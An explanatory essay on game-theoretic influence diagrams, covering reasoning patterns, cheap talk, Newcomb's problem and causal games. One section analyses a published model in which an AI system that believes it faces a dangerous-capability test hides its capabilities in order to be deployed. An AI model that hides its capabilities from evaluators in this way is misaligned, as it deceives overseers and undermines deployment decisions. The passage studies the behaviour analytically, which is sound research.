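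## What the four-pattern theorem proves and where it fails

Pfeffer and Gal prove that if all players use well-distinguishing strategies, every motivated decision shows at least one of the four patterns. They also prove that if a decision shows a pattern, some probabilities and payoffs would make it motivated.

An analyst who finds no pattern can therefore conclude, under the restriction on strategies, that the player gains nothing by choosing one action over another. Finding a pattern is much less informative, because the choice may still not matter. For example, suppose going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 6 and a lazy applicant's by 7, while getting a job adds only 5. Nobody would go, whatever the employer did, so the employer would never learn anything from a degree, but the graph would still show the signaling pattern. Antos and Pfeffer add that in zero-sum games, where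 one player's gain is the other's loss, a player never has a reason to signal anything useful, whatever the graph looks like.

### Responding to a message that means nothing

A player with a well-distinguishing strategy treats two observations differently only when the difference matters to their own payoff. A two-player version of Antos and Pfeffer's card game shows why the theorem needs this restriction.

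As in the previous section, the messenger reports the card to the guesser, truthfully or not, and gets $10, $5 or $2 for a guess of "high", "medium" or "low". The three cards are equally likely, and the guesser wins $10 for naming the right one.

Suppose the guesser believes every message. The messenger then always says "high", so the guesser always guesses high and is right a third of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a message that never changes contains no information, so the guesser could not do better by ignoring it. Antos and Pfeffer describe an equilibrium of this kind in their shorter 2008 paper.

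The messenger's decision is clearly motivated, since saying "high" earns $10 and saying "low" earns $2. But it shows none of the four patterns:

- The message affects the messenger's payoff only through the guess, so it has no direct effect.
- It affects the guesser's payoff only through the guess, so there is no manipulation.
- The card doesn't affect the messenger's payoff except through the message, so there is no signaling.
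- The message doesn't change what else the guesser can see, so there is no revealing-denying.

The messenger cares which message to send only because the guesser responds to something irrelevant. A well-distinguishing guesser would treat all three messages alike, so the messenger would have no reason to prefer one. Pfeffer and Gal show that every game has at least one Nash equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies, so an analyst who considers only these strategies will always have a solution.

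### The simplification algorithm

Antos and Pfeffer use the theorem to shrink games before solving them:

1. Assume that every decision is effective.
2. Test each decision for the four patterns. If a decision has none, replace it with a chance node that makes every action equally likely, and delete the arrows into it.
3. Repeat the tests until every remaining decision passes, because removing one decision can remove another's pattern.
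4. Delete ignorable information links using Milch and Koller's method.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a full round changes nothing.

Any equilibrium of the smaller game, combined with the random choices from step 2, is an equilibrium of the original. A player whose decision has no pattern gets the same expected payoff from every action, so no action is better than choosing at random. If any other player could gain by deviating in the original game, they could gain by the same deviation in the smaller one, which is impossible in equilibrium.

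The algorithm's running time is at most proportional to D²N²E, where D is the number of decisions, N the number of nodes and E the number of arrows. For a graph with 10 decisions, 50 nodes and 200 arrows, D²N²E is 50 million, which is little work for a computer. Signaling and revealing-denying take the longest to test, because the algorithm has to check whether paths are open given what the players know. It stores the answers to save time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general, so running the algorithm first adds comparatively little time even if it removes nothing.

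Antos and Pfeffer also argue that the order of the tests doesn't matter. If deletions only remove patterns, a decision that fails the tests now would also fail later, so every order ends with the same graph. But their proof treats the set of variables a player knows as fixed, and the previous section showed that deleting an information link can create a pattern. To complete the proof, they would have to show that the deletions their algorithm makes never create a pattern. Without that, different orders might simplify a game by different amounts, though each would still lead to equilibria of the original.

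### Working through the card game

The full card game also includes the matcher, who sees the card and wins $10 if the guesser, having seen the matcher's guess, makes the same one. The arrows are:

card→message, card→match, message→guess, match→guess, card→guesser's payoff, match→matcher's payoff, guess→all three payoffs

Each player has three options, so a tree of their choices has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 leaves, or endpoints. The shorter paper also counts the three possible cards, which gives 81. Koller and Milch's method of solving a game in parts doesn't help here, because all three decisions are in the same strongly connected component.

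In Antos and Pfeffer's account, the algorithm first replaces the messenger with a random message, because the card does not affect the messenger's payoff. The guesser can ignore a random message, so the card no longer helps the matcher predict the guess, and the matcher can ignore the card. The matcher's guess then gives no information about the card, so the guesser can ignore the matcher's guess too. This leaves two separate problems, each with a tree of nine leaves. The guesser has to name one of three cards without any information, and the matcher has to predict one of three guesses.

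The first step in this account is too quick. The full game contains a path that the two-player version lacks, and that the previous section's account of the messenger overlooked:

card→match→guess→messenger's payoff

The messenger therefore passes the signaling test in the first round. If the algorithm deleted links one at a time, it would get stuck here, as edge removal did with the film star and the robot. But the published pseudocode prunes by edge addition, which restores no information links in this game. The message is then connected to nothing, and the messenger fails all four tests in the second round. This matches the result that Antos and Pfeffer give.

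The savings grow quickly with the number of matchers. With n matchers, the tree has 3^(2+n) leaves, and the algorithm reduces it to n + 1 trees with nine leaves each. For ten matchers, that is 531,441 leaves before simplification and 99 after. Antos and Pfeffer don't estimate the savings in a typical game, partly because a typical game is hard to define.

### When a sender with no stake in the facts is believed

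In the simplified card game, everyone ignores the messenger's messages. Economists would call these messages cheap talk, because sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff and the sender hasn't committed to being truthful. An equilibrium in which messages convey nothing is usually called a **babbling equilibrium**. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) uses this term and notes that such an equilibrium always exists. A game may also have informative equilibria.

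In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study senders who, like the messenger, have preferences that do not depend on the facts. They find that such a sender can gain credibility by "degrading self-serving information".

The two-player card game shows how. The messenger cannot be believed when naming the card, because "high" always pays best. Suppose instead that the messenger says only whether the card is medium. If the message is "medium", the guesser guesses medium, and the messenger gets $5. If the message is "not medium", the card is equally likely to be high or low, so the guesser is willing to choose between them at random. If the guesser says "high" with probability 3/8 and "low" with probability 5/8, the messenger expects

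3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5

Both messages are worth $5 to the messenger, so the messenger has no reason to lie. The guesser is always right about medium cards and right half the time about the others, so the guesser is right two-thirds of the time overall.

| Equilibrium | Messenger's average | Guesser's average | Who breaks the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages, random guesses | $5.67 | $3.33 | nobody |
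| Messenger always says "high", guesser believes every message | $10 | $3.33 | guesser |
| Messenger truthfully says whether the card is medium | $5 | $6.67 | messenger |

Requiring well-distinguishing strategies rules out the last two equilibria for different reasons. In one, the credulous guesser responds to a message that contains no information. In the other, the truthful messenger sends different messages for different cards, although the card doesn't affect the messenger's payoff. The guesser in this second case meets the requirement, because the message helps them guess.

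A sender can also profit from being informative. Suppose a placement agency knows whether an applicant is suited to sales or to accounts, and the two are equally likely. The agency earns a fee of 3 if the employer hires the applicant for sales and 2 if it hires them for accounts. The employer gains 1 from a suitable hire and loses 2 from an unsuitable one, so without advice it would hire nobody.

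The agency can't be fully honest, because it would always recommend sales if the employer trusted it. But suppose it recommends sales for everyone who suits sales and for half of those who suit accounts. Two-thirds of the people it recommends for sales are then suitable, which makes the employer indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. If the employer hires two-thirds of them, either recommendation earns the agency an average fee of 2. The lower reliability of the agency's claims about sales makes them believable, because if they were more reliable, the employer would hire everyone recommended for sales and the agency would always recommend it.

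Lipnowski and Ravid describe the most a sender can achieve this way using the quasiconcave envelope of the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's belief. The best fee available to the agency is 2 when the employer leans towards accounts and 3 when it leans towards sales, so the most it can achieve is the lower of these, 2. If the agency could bind itself to the same recommendations, the employer could safely hire everyone recommended for sales, and the average fee would rise to 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 2 = 2.75.

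A sender with several facts to report can make comparisons. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that an expert whose bias is obvious can still communicate credibly across several dimensions. For instance, a referee who wants two equally promising applicants to get jobs may be believed about which is better, since praising one means playing down the other. The restriction would also exclude this case if the referee's payoff didn't depend on which applicant was better.

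Some biased senders cannot do this. In the conflict game in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), every type of sender strictly prefers more cooperation from the receiver. If two messages led to different amounts of cooperation, all types would send the one that led to more, so the only equilibria are babbling equilibria. Even an arbitrarily small difference between types in the cost of a message makes some communication possible.

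### How fragile these equilibria are

The truthful messenger is exactly indifferent between two messages, and a small change in payoffs can break that indifference. Suppose some messengers value a guess of "high" at $10.10 and others at $9.90, and the guesser can't tell them apart. With the guessing probabilities above, the first group would always say "not medium" and the second would always say "medium", whatever the card was, so the guesser would learn about the messenger's tastes but nothing about the card.

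*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a general result by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in the class of games Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied, no informative equilibrium survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences, as long as those preferences still don't depend on the facts. This supports Pfeffer and Gal's restriction, because the equilibria the restriction excludes may not last in practice.

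But other small changes would preserve the informative equilibrium. If the messenger gained one extra cent by telling the truth about whether the card was medium, telling the truth would be strictly better than lying. The graph would then contain arrows from the card and the message to the messenger's payoff, so the algorithm would find the signaling pattern and keep the message. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* studies two-state games in which the sender's preferences depend slightly on the facts. Only some informative equilibria survive in these games.

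The algorithm's verdict can therefore depend on a motive so weak that most analysts would leave it out of the diagram. This does little harm if the analyst only wants to find an equilibrium. But to show that a message can't influence anyone, the analyst must also argue that the sender really is indifferent to the facts and that indifferent senders don't tell the truth. Antos and Pfeffer say that the restriction is reasonable for computer agents, but that people may well respond to signals that don't affect their payoffs.

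### Testing the patterns as advice

People don't have to play an equilibrium to benefit from the patterns. For the experiment in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* (2009), Antos and Pfeffer chose a repeated game that was too hard to solve and probably had many equilibria.

A principal and an agent each receive five colored chips, which the other can't see. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five board and has to give up a chip of the matching color to enter each square. Before the agent moves, the principal may give the agent some chips. Each chip the principal keeps is worth 50 points, and each step the agent takes towards the opposite corner is worth 65.

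Half the agents are "goal-lovers", who score by getting close to that corner, and half are "chip-lovers", who score by keeping chips. The principal doesn't know which kind it has. After each round, the same pair plays again with probability 0.9, so a chip-lover may want to move a little to keep the principal generous.

The algorithm found five reasons for acting in a four-round version of the game. Both players' choices have direct effects. A gift of chips manipulates the agent by making it easier for the agent to move. The agent's move signals its type, and a gift also helps the principal learn the agent's type for later rounds.

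For each reason, the program estimated how many points an action would gain, but it never recommended an action. A principal who asked about giving away three particular chips would learn how many points the gift itself would lose, how many the agent's extra movement would probably gain, and how many the information about the agent's type might add in the next round.

To make these estimates, the program assumed that people think only about the current round and are more likely to choose better actions, but don't always choose the best one. The probability of an action was proportional to e^(λπ), where π is the player's expected score from it and λ was 0.5, a value that matched how people played in a trial run.

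Eighteen people took part in two sessions, and half of them could ask for advice. Antos and Pfeffer divided each person's average score in a role by the average for everyone in that role, so that 1 was a typical result. People with access to advice averaged 1.19 and the others 0.87, a difference of 37% that was significant at the 1% level. (The paper's introduction describes the comparison differently, as one between people who actively used the advice and everyone else. That would be weaker evidence, since the people who chose to use it might have been better players anyway.)

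The raw scores are less encouraging:

| Player and opponent | Principal | Goal-lover | Chip-lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised, against advised | 297.5 | 20.5 | 130 |
| Advised, against unadvised | 605 | 60.5 | 150 |
| Unadvised, against advised | 297.5 | 140 | 100 |
| Unadvised, against unadvised | 295 | 60 | 130 |

Advice doubled a principal's score against an unadvised agent but made no difference against an advised one. When both players had advice, principals and chip-lovers scored about the same as when neither did, and goal-lovers scored less. Goal-lovers facing an advised principal averaged 140 without advice and 20.5 with it, contrary to Antos and Pfeffer's conclusion that a player is always better off with advice. With only eighteen people spread over twelve cells, each cell had few games, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

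It is also unclear how much the patterns themselves contributed. Antos and Pfeffer kept the advice window plain and gave everyone the same two minutes, to rule out effects of the interface or of extra time. But the program also showed principals the probability that their agent was a goal-lover, which is useful even without an explanation of the four patterns. A third group that received only this probability would have helped separate its effect from that of the patterns.

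### When players disagree about the graph

Everything so far assumes that the players agree on the graph. Game theorists usually handle disagreement with a **common prior**, a single probability distribution over possible games that all players start from. Their beliefs then differ only because they have different private information. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014, first published in 2008), by Gal and Pfeffer, builds layers of beliefs on top of MAIDs, assuming a common prior.

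In their 2011 extension, Antos and Pfeffer drop the requirement. They represent a game as a set of blocks, each containing one model of the world and the players' beliefs. Arrows show which blocks a player in a given block considers possible. They report that every decision worth deliberating about still shows one of the extended patterns. In *Human Factors in Computer Decision-Making*, Antos (2011) says this lets an analyst ask, without solving the game, whether one player would want to lie to another.

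A player may act on patterns that are missing from the real game. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example. An AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capabilities as high or low, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

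The human is testing the system's honesty and already knows its capabilities. But the system believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. In the game it imagines, the human sees only the report, gains 1 by deploying a system with low capabilities and loses 5 by deploying one with high capabilities. The system also believes the human sees the game this way.

The four tests give different results for the two graphs. In the real game, the report directly affects what the human gains from deployment, so the system's decision shows manipulation in Pfeffer and Gal's sense. In the imagined game, the decision shows none of the four patterns. The system benefits from deployment whatever its capabilities are, just as the messenger benefits from a guess of "high" whatever the card is.

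Foxabbott and colleagues nevertheless expect the system to hide high capabilities, because they assume it thinks the human expects an honest report. A human who expected that would deploy only systems that reported low capabilities. The system therefore always reports low capabilities and expects to be deployed every time. The real human knows the truth and deploys the system only when its report is accurate, which is nine times in ten. The system's average utility is 0.8 and the human's is 0.9. If the system had understood the test, it would have been honest, and both would have received 1.

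No common prior could produce these beliefs, because the system is certain that a particular game is being played and the human is certain that it is not. Nash equilibria still exist, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that they are a poor guide here. In one equilibrium, the human deploys at random in the imagined game. This doesn't lower the human's expected utility, because the human knows that game isn't real, but the system has no reason to expect such behavior from someone it believes to be rational.

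Their alternative is to limit how many layers of beliefs about beliefs the players have. The analyst starts at the deepest layer, where one player treats the others' behavior as fixed. After finding that player's best response, the analyst works up to the real game. This gives the result above, in which the system hides its capabilities and the human catches it.

The answer depends on what the analyst assumes at the deepest layer. Suppose the system instead thought that the human expected every system to report low capabilities. In the imagined game, the human would then learn nothing from a report of "low", and deploying would still be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the human also ignored a report of "high", the system would expect to be deployed whatever it said and would have no reason to hide anything.

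## Hidden causes of the choice itself

In earlier versions of the job market, applicants either knew their own temperament or made a choice that didn't depend on it. But people can also act on causes they don't notice. Suppose hard-working applicants feel drawn to university without knowing why, so 80% of them go, compared with 20% of lazy applicants. The employer learns each applicant's temperament from a former teacher and hires all the hard workers and no one else, so a degree can't help anyone get a job.

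Graduates still do better on average. Four in five are hard-working and end with 5 − 1 = 4, while the rest lose 2 on the degree and get no job, so graduates average 2.8. Non-graduates average only 1. But the average would be 1 if a ministry sent everyone to university, and 2.5 if it kept everyone at home.

The open back-door path D1←T→D2→U1 accounts for most of this reversal. An agent who observes every parent of its decision can ignore such paths, as shown earlier, but this applicant doesn't observe temperament, which is a parent of the decision. Should an applicant who wants a high payoff compare 2.8 with 1, or 1 with 2.5?

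### Newcomb's problem as a graph

Philosophers have argued about a starker version of this question since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A person can take one closed box or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. Earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The graph has five arrows:

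disposition→choice, disposition→prediction, prediction→contents, contents→payoff, choice→payoff

Conditioning on the choice gives these expected payoffs:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Intervening on the choice deletes the arrow from disposition to choice, so the probability q that the closed box is full no longer depends on the choice. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

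Someone who takes one box has a 99% chance of finding the million, compared with 1% for someone who takes both. Conditioning on the choice therefore favors one box by $979,000, while intervening on it favors two boxes by $1,000. The $980,000 difference comes from the back-door path choice←disposition→prediction→contents→payoff. Conditioning favors one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

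**Evidential decision theory** recommends the option with the highest expected payoff given that the agent chooses it. **Causal decision theory** counts only what the choice causes. Nozick found that people divided almost evenly over Newcomb's problem, and that many on each side thought the other side silly. Horwich (2022; first published 1985) argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the dispute.

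People who take one box usually leave richer, which is the main argument for doing so. Causal decision theorists answer that this compares people who faced boxes with different contents. Among those whose closed box was full, the people who took both boxes left with $1,001,000, and those who took one left with $1,000,000. Similarly, graduates in the job market do better on average than non-graduates, but hard workers do better by not getting a degree.

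Newcomb's problem may be less unusual than it looks. Poellinger (2012), in *Concrete Causation*, recounts David Lewis's argument that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In Poellinger's version, two prisoners serve one month each if both stay silent and three months each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves twelve months. If the two think alike, each prisoner's choice is evidence of what the other will do, although neither choice affects the other. Conditional on a prisoner's own choice, the expected sentence is shorter for silence than for confessing when the probability that the two choose alike exceeds 6/7.

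### Whether a choice is an intervention

Pearl blames the puzzle on a confusion between acts and actions. An act is an event that an observer might predict from its causes, and an action is an intervention. On this view, someone deciding what to do is considering actions, so they should delete the arrow from disposition to choice and take both boxes.

One objection is that deleting the arrow assumes the point in dispute. No ministry or coin flip overrides the person's disposition, and the predictor was right about 99% of earlier players, many of whom presumably also felt they were deciding freely.

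Meek and Glymour argued in 1994 that causal and evidential decision theorists can share one rule, conditioning on what they believe they are doing, and disagree about what kind of event a decision is. People who regard their decision as an intervention should condition on an intervention, which gives the causal answer. People who think their decision follows from their disposition should condition on an ordinary act, which gives the evidential answer.

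The case for taking both boxes then depends on the belief that deliberate decisions are independent of disposition. That belief is false if the predictor foresees such decisions 99% of the time. Causal decision theorists want to recommend taking both boxes even to someone who rejects it.

In *Causal reasoning and backtracking*, Joyce (2009) describes how an agent can suppose that an event happens, hold the probabilities of its causes fixed, and work out what would follow. The agent doesn't have to believe that an intervention has occurred or even could occur.

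Joyce uses "backtracking" for reasoning from an event back to its causes and then on to their other effects. Suppose Jacob crams frantically before an exam. Cramming may raise his mark a little, but it is also a sign that he hasn't studied, so someone who sees him cramming should expect a worse mark.

Joyce separates the two kinds of evidence. The front-door part is the effect's probability under do(c), minus the average of that probability over all the values c might take. The back-door part is whatever remains of the change that comes from learning c. The same subtraction works for expected payoffs. If half of all players take one box, the average payoff is $500,500, and Newcomb's problem divides like this:

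| Choice | Expected payoff given the choice | Difference from average | Front-door part | Back-door part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | +$489,500 | −$500 | +$490,000 |
| Two boxes | $11,000 | −$489,500 | +$500 | −$490,000 |

Joyce shows that the division is the same whether causation is a matter of interventions, counterfactuals or raised probabilities, as long as the analyst describes the causal situation correctly. Two-boxers therefore don't need Pearl's account of causation.

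But the division doesn't show which part should guide a choice. A one-boxer can accept every figure in the table and still want the good news worth $490,000. Joyce leaves it out on the premise, which the one-boxer rejects, that rational agents choose acts "on the basis of their causal efficacy, not their auspiciousness". Poellinger quotes this premise from an earlier book.

### The tickle defence

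Some philosophers argue that evidential decision theory also recommends both boxes, at least for people who know themselves well. If a hidden disposition affects a choice, it presumably does so through some urge or "tickle" that the agent can feel:

disposition→inclination→choice

The **tickle defence** relies on the fact that knowing the inclination blocks the back-door path. The choice then provides no further evidence about the disposition, and conditioning on the choice gives the same answer as intervening on it.

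In the job market, suppose everyone who feels drawn to university has gone and nobody else has. The expected payoffs are:

| Applicant | Chance of being hard-working | Goes to university | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels drawn to university | 80% | 2.8 | 4 |
| Doesn't | 20% | −0.8 | 1 |

Applicants who notice how they feel should stay at home in either case. They need to know only the feeling through which their temperament affects their choice, not the temperament itself.

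Applicants have to calculate the figures 4 and −0.8 from the graph and the payoffs, because nobody has ever acted against their inclination and so past records don't contain them. This is the positivity problem again, and it is worse for someone who wants to rely on evidence alone.

A more serious objection is that people may not notice everything that influences their choices. A predictor with a brain scanner might detect something that affects the choice without producing any feeling. The graph then needs a second arrow from disposition to choice, so knowing the inclination no longer blocks every path. If the predictor is 99% accurate even among people who report the same inclination, conditioning on the choice still favors taking one box.

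In *Chapter 4: Decision*, Jeffrey treats Newcomb problems as cases in which agents see their acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions they would like to change. He looks for an evidential answer in how an agent's probabilities shift. According to Poellinger, Jeffrey eventually concluded that Newcomb's puzzle is not a legitimate decision problem, because the agent can't free its decision from the correlation with the prediction. That may be right about what counts as a decision, but an agent facing the boxes still has to act.

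### Spohn's causal argument for one box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended taking both boxes for many years before arguing that causal decision theorists should take one. In his graph, the common cause of the choice and the prediction is the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, aims and principles from which the agent decides.

Pearl would cut the arrow from this decision situation to the choice. Spohn keeps it, because without it the choice would no longer follow from the agent's own reasoning. Spohn then gives rules for simplifying the graph by removing the decision situation. In the simpler graph, an arrow runs from the choice to the prediction. This arrow represents the fact that the same reasoning led to both, not backward causation. The agent uses the simpler graph to compare its options and finds that taking one box is better.

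Poellinger objects that the new arrow still needs an explanation. If it stands for a common cause, and that cause is again the decision situation, the explanation never ends. If it stands for some past state that the agent can't change, the agent is only discovering an inclination it already had, and the argument would be evidential after all.

Poellinger also recommends taking one box, but does so by joining the act and the prediction with an undirected link that remains when someone intervenes on the act. The link fits the ordinary meaning of a reliable prediction, though Poellinger concedes that it would not work as an account of physical causes. Because the link is a one-to-one function, it suits a perfect predictor better than one that is right 99% of the time.

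### A predictor that reads the rule

Now suppose the agent is a computer program and the predictor reads its code. The common cause is then the agent's decision rule, which in a mechanised graph has a node of its own. Two directed paths lead from the rule to the payoff:

- rule→prediction→contents→payoff
- rule→choice→payoff

Changing the rule before the predictor reads it changes what goes into the box. If the predictor misreads 1% of programs, the rule "take one box" earns $990,000 on average and "take both" earns $11,000. Conditioning gave the same figures, but here they measure the effect of an intervention on the rule. Causal decision theorists accept this and agree that an agent who can choose its rule in advance should choose "take one box".

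Decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do after the reading. If the agent intervenes only on its choice, the contents of the boxes stay the same, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent may wish it had a different rule, but it is too late to get one.

Supporters of functional decision theory reply that an agent can't choose an act separately from its rule, because deliberating is how the agent applies the rule. They therefore intervene on the rule's output wherever it appears, including in the predictor's earlier calculation. Their hardest case is when both boxes are open and the agent can see the million. Under their theory, the agent should still leave the $1,000, although it could take it and keep the million too. Causal decision theorists also face an awkward case, since an agent that followed their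 advice would pay to stop following it if it could do so before the reading.

The graph can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about which node the agent controls. The employer that committed to hiring 61% of non-graduates faced a similar difficulty, because it would have preferred a different rule once applicants had chosen.

### The greedy casino

In Newcomb's problem, the second box is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the agent's disposition. In other problems, the best choice depends on the hidden cause, so agents can gain by considering their inclinations.

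Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Gamblers don't realize that their choice of machine depends on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino does know, and sets the chance of winning accordingly. The four situations are equally likely:

| Gambler and lights | Gambler's inclination | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
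|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of 30%, so inspectors assign recruited gamblers to machines at random. Under this test, each machine pays out 30% of the time, and the casino passes.

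Gamblers who always play the machine they are not drawn to win 45% of the time. Knowing about the drunkenness and the lights would not improve their odds, because that machine is the better one in all four rows.

Standard learning algorithms miss this because they look for the machine with the higher average payout, and both machines average 30%. In Bareinboim and colleagues' simulations, several such algorithms did no better than choosing at random. Randomizing removes the hidden influence on the choice, but it also discards what the inclination reveals about the payout.

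The alternative is to treat the inclination as an observation. For someone inclined towards machine x, the rule is to choose the machine a that maximizes

E[payout if the gambler plays a | inclination is x]

With two machines, a gambler can work this out from the casino's ordinary records and the inspectors' results. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to machine 1 were already inclined to play it, and such people win 15% of the time. If w is the rate for the other half, then

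0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × w

so w is 0.45. With more machines, the two sets of records may not be enough. An experimenter can then stop gamblers just before they play, record the machine they were about to use, assign one at random, and compare results among people with the same intention.

People often change their minds, so it is unclear what counts as an inclination. *Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the last choice the agent was about to carry out. This gives experimenters something definite to record, but a gambler who has learned to reverse every impulse may no longer have the same impulses. The 45% also depends on the casino not noticing the new strategy.

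An inclination is sometimes worth following. Suppose the employer hires only graduates who pass an exam, which hard workers always pass and lazy applicants always fail. Applicants don't know their temperament, but they feel drawn to university at the usual rates. Sending everyone to university gives an average payoff of 1, and keeping everyone at home gives 0. If those drawn to university go and the others stay at home, the average is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. A ministry that ran a randomized trial without asking applicants about their inclinations would conclude that everyone should go.

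Maiti and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a police officer must decide whether to shoot an armed suspect. A law against shooting gives the officer an average payoff of −0.2. An officer with well-trained instincts gets −0.11 by following them, and one with poor instincts gets −0.99. The law therefore helps the officer with poor instincts and hurts the one with well-trained instincts, but a standard analysis that ignores instincts can't distinguish the two cases.

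### Games where players can use their inclinations

When several players have such inclinations, each must also consider how the others use theirs. Maiti and colleagues distinguish three kinds of action:

- A **natural action** follows the inclination.
- An **interventional action** ignores it and fixes a choice.
- A **counterfactual action** applies a rule that says what to do for each inclination.

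The third kind includes the other two as special cases.

Their main example changes the prisoner's dilemma by giving each prisoner hidden circumstances, such as the quality of the defense lawyer. The circumstances are bad with probability 0.6 and affect both the prisoner's inclination and the payoffs. Averaged over the circumstances, the payoffs form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner gets −1 if both stay silent and −1.9 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets −0.5 and the other gets −7.

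In one version, the prisoners have good instincts. They feel inclined to stay silent when their circumstances are favorable and to betray otherwise, and both get 0 if they follow these instincts. In a second version, the instincts are reversed, and following them gives each prisoner about −2.4. Prisoners who ignore their instincts can't tell the versions apart, and betray each other in both.

The first prisoner's average payoffs in the second version are:

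| First prisoner | Second follows instinct | Second stays silent | Second betrays | Second reverses instinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instinct | −2.4 | −1.2 | −8.9 | −7.7 |
| Stays silent | −2.6 | −1.0 | −7.0 | −5.3 |
| Betrays | 0 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| Reverses instinct | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual betrayal is no longer an equilibrium, because either prisoner could raise their payoff from −1.9 to 0 by reversing their instinct instead. If both reverse their instincts, both get 0, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

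The prisoners do better because their inclinations reveal circumstances that change the payoffs, so this doesn't solve the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The two prisoners' circumstances are independent of each other, so neither needs to treat their own choice as a sign of what the other will do. In Lewis's argument, however, one prisoner's choice is evidence about the other's.

Having more kinds of action can also hurt. In another of the paper's games, the second player can follow an inclination or ignore it. If the first player has only the same two options, the second follows, the first ignores, and both get 0. If the first player can also reverse an inclination, reversing is better for the first player whatever the second does. If the second still followed, the first would get 2 and the second −2, so the second stops following and both get −1.

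Maiti and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage in which players choose which kinds of action to allow themselves. In this example, the first player would give up the ability to reverse. But once the second player relies on that promise, breaking it would raise the first player's payoff from 0 to 2. The solution works only if players can really restrict themselves, such as by refusing to notice their inclinations, and the other players know they have done so.

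Maiti and colleagues argue that the causal games of Hammond and colleagues can't represent any of this, because decision nodes in those games have no natural cause and the framework assumes there are no hidden common causes. An analyst could represent much of it by adding a chance node for the inclination and an information link from that node to the decision. Each row of the table above would then be an ordinary decision rule. Maiti and colleagues reply that such additions would turn the older framework into theirs. The two frameworks therefore differ mostly in notation when the player can observe the inclination, but an analyst who leaves the inclination out of the graph will miss strategies that the player could use.

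### Repeated games and poker

*Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the framework to games with several moves. It tests tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, in a repeated version of its prisoner's dilemma. Against a player who follows good instincts, tit-for-tat averages −3.56 per round, while the instinctive player averages −0.08. Always betraying would do better, averaging −2.4.

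The table above explains the result, because following good instincts has the same effect as reversing bad ones. The instinctive player betrays 60% of the time, so tit-for-tat, which copies each move one round later, does too. The copied move is unrelated to the current circumstances, which change independently from round to round. Tit-for-tat therefore averages 0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.4 × (−5.3) = −3.56. It punishes each betrayal, even though the betrayal was only a response to that round's circumstances.

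Their other experiment uses Kuhn poker, a simple game with three cards and one round of betting. In their version, players have an intuition about the opponent's card, based on body language, that is right 80% of the time. Players who used this intuition profited over repeated games against opponents who followed the standard equilibrium strategy and ignored body language.

If the players take turns going first, the equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, but only against opponents who know nothing beyond their own card and the bets. Someone who can often read the other player's card is playing a different game, so the experiment measures the value of extra information more than it exposes a flaw in equilibrium reasoning. The profit also depends on opponents not hiding or faking their body language. If an opponent learned to fake it, their body language would change from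 an unnoticed influence into a deliberate signal, and the player reading it would again need to know the opponent's rule.
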